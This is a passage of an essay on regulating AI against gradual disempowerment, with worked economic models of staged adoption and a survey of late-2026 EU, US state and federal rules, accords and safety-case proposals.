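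People could instead try the technology in a tenth of the economy. Suppose that the trial would reveal the truth and that the damage is proportional to the scale of use, so a harmful technology would cost 10 instead of 100. If the technology is good, one tenth of the economy benefits immediately and the rest waits, which reduces the total benefit from 10 to 8.2. The trial is worth

$$0.9\times 8.2 - 0.1\times 10 = 6.38.$$

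That is far better than adopting everywhere at once, and nearly as good as waiting would be if waiting revealed as much.

Gans develops the critics' reply in a model with two periods. Regulators detect a harm only if people use AI, and wider use makes detection more likely. If $b$ is the benefit per period, $d$ the damage from harmful AI and $\delta$ the weight on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below

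$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b},$$

provided that people can reverse it. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs imply a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 5 and a weight of 0.9, this limit is about 32%. Without learning it would be 20%. Between those two limits, people lose on average in the first period, but they accept this because they gain useful information for the second.

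If adoption is irreversible, then with the same numbers, adopting everything at once is best only when the probability of harm is below about 12%. At 15%, it is best to start by adopting roughly three-quarters. So irreversibility is a reason for caution even in a model designed to show the value of learning by doing.

Acemoglu and the economist Todd Lensman make the opposite assumption, that people learn as time passes, however much they use the technology. In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries will be unable to switch back. The best policy in the model is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage.

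In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, people initially think there is a 20% chance that the new technology will prove disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. The faster-growing technology is adopted more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The published version (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) limits this result to cases where the damage would be large.

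Without regulation, firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Riskier industries may also adopt before safer ones. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider taxing use, or letting low-risk industries adopt freely while others wait.

People who make this reply assume that every year without a disaster is evidence of safety. This is reasonable for accidents, which could happen at any time, but much less so for gradual disempowerment. If governments stop listening to citizens only after AI has replaced most officials, then twenty years without a disaster while half the officials remain are little evidence about what happens later. Small trials are limited in the same way, because one automated tax office can't show what a fully automated state would do.

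In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning, and for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed. They recommend a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology by each date, which regulators adjust as they learn more. The cap works even if the company knows more than the regulator about the risks and cares less about harm to others. If the company goes more slowly than the limit, it probably wants to wait in case bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too.

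An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. Both proposals assume a regulator that acts for society as a whole. That is a large assumption when the harm is a government losing interest in its citizens, since the government would be regulating a technology that makes it less dependent on them.

### Choosing which technologies come first

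Regulators can also influence the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues propose delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Risk-reducing technologies can make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it, or replace it. Governments already take this approach when they subsidise solar power as a substitute for coal. Buterin, a techno-optimist, similarly wants to accelerate technologies that favour defence.

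Modest changes in timing can be enough to protect people. If a dangerous technology is three years away and the defence against it is five years away, people will be exposed for two years. Delaying the technology by a year and bringing the defence forward by a year closes the gap. This is compatible with most of what Barnett and colleagues say about inevitability, because they accept that governments can delay a technology even if they can't prevent it.

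To guard against disempowerment, governments could fund AI that helps citizens understand bills, check official decisions or organise, while holding back automated policing and weapons. Public money may be necessary because governments and companies that want to replace their staff will pay well for AI that can do it, while citizens have less money to spend on tools for monitoring them.

Someone still has to decide which technologies reduce risk, and Collingridge's dilemma makes that difficult. A system that finds like-minded voters for a campaign could also find dissidents for the police. But deciding which of two technologies should come first takes less foresight than deciding whether to ban one forever, and a mistake about the order is usually easier to correct.

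### Who has to prove what in late 2026

European law places more of the burden on AI developers than American law does. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model.

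The EU's code of practice for these companies singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. These are mainly accidents and misuse, though manipulating voters would directly reduce those voters' influence.

*The Stories We Govern By* describes the AI Act as focused on present harms instead of speculative future ones. That description fits the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses better than its rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules require human oversight of AI in areas such as hiring, policing and the courts. They come closest to protecting people's influence, because they keep someone in a position to refuse. But the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for some products, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

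Some US states have gone further than the federal government. Illinois legislators have taken up an AI bill, SB 315, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Gradual disempowerment would not count under this definition however bad it became, because it would not happen in a single incident.

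The federal government leaves the burden of justification with people who want restrictions. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Courts can't enforce it, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". Auditors might catch a careless developer, but the reported terms don't address what happens to the influence of people whom AI replaces.

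Trump also vowed that month never to "stifle" AI. The Stossel column in PJ Media quotes his reason: "Whoever wins AI, wins." On this view, people who want to slow AI have to show that AI would do more harm than falling behind China would. The column also mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take "50% ownership". The proposal addresses the distribution of power more directly than any of the safety rules, because it concerns who owns AI and receives the profits. Thierer objects that a government that owned half would probably not develop very good AI. Public ownership could also make the state less dependent on taxpayers, as oil revenue does.

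OpenAI has moved further from permissionless innovation than the White House. In September it called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters, and it has proposed that developers make a safety case before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil operators after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. Requiring them for AI would place the initial burden of proof on the developer, roughly as the strong precautionary principle does, though "safe enough" is a much lower standard than harmless.

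This requirement makes sense for accidents and misuse, because the developer has the best evidence about its own model, and outsiders may never see that evidence. But it could concentrate power if only the largest companies could afford to meet it. A developer could also show that its model reliably obeys its operators without addressing whether a government might use the model to replace its police.

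A developer can't answer that question before training a model, because the answer depends on who later uses the model and for what. The government that wants to use the model can answer it better. A legislature could require the government to show, before automating arrests or tax assessments, how citizens would appeal to a person who could overrule the machine, and how long it would take to put people back in charge.
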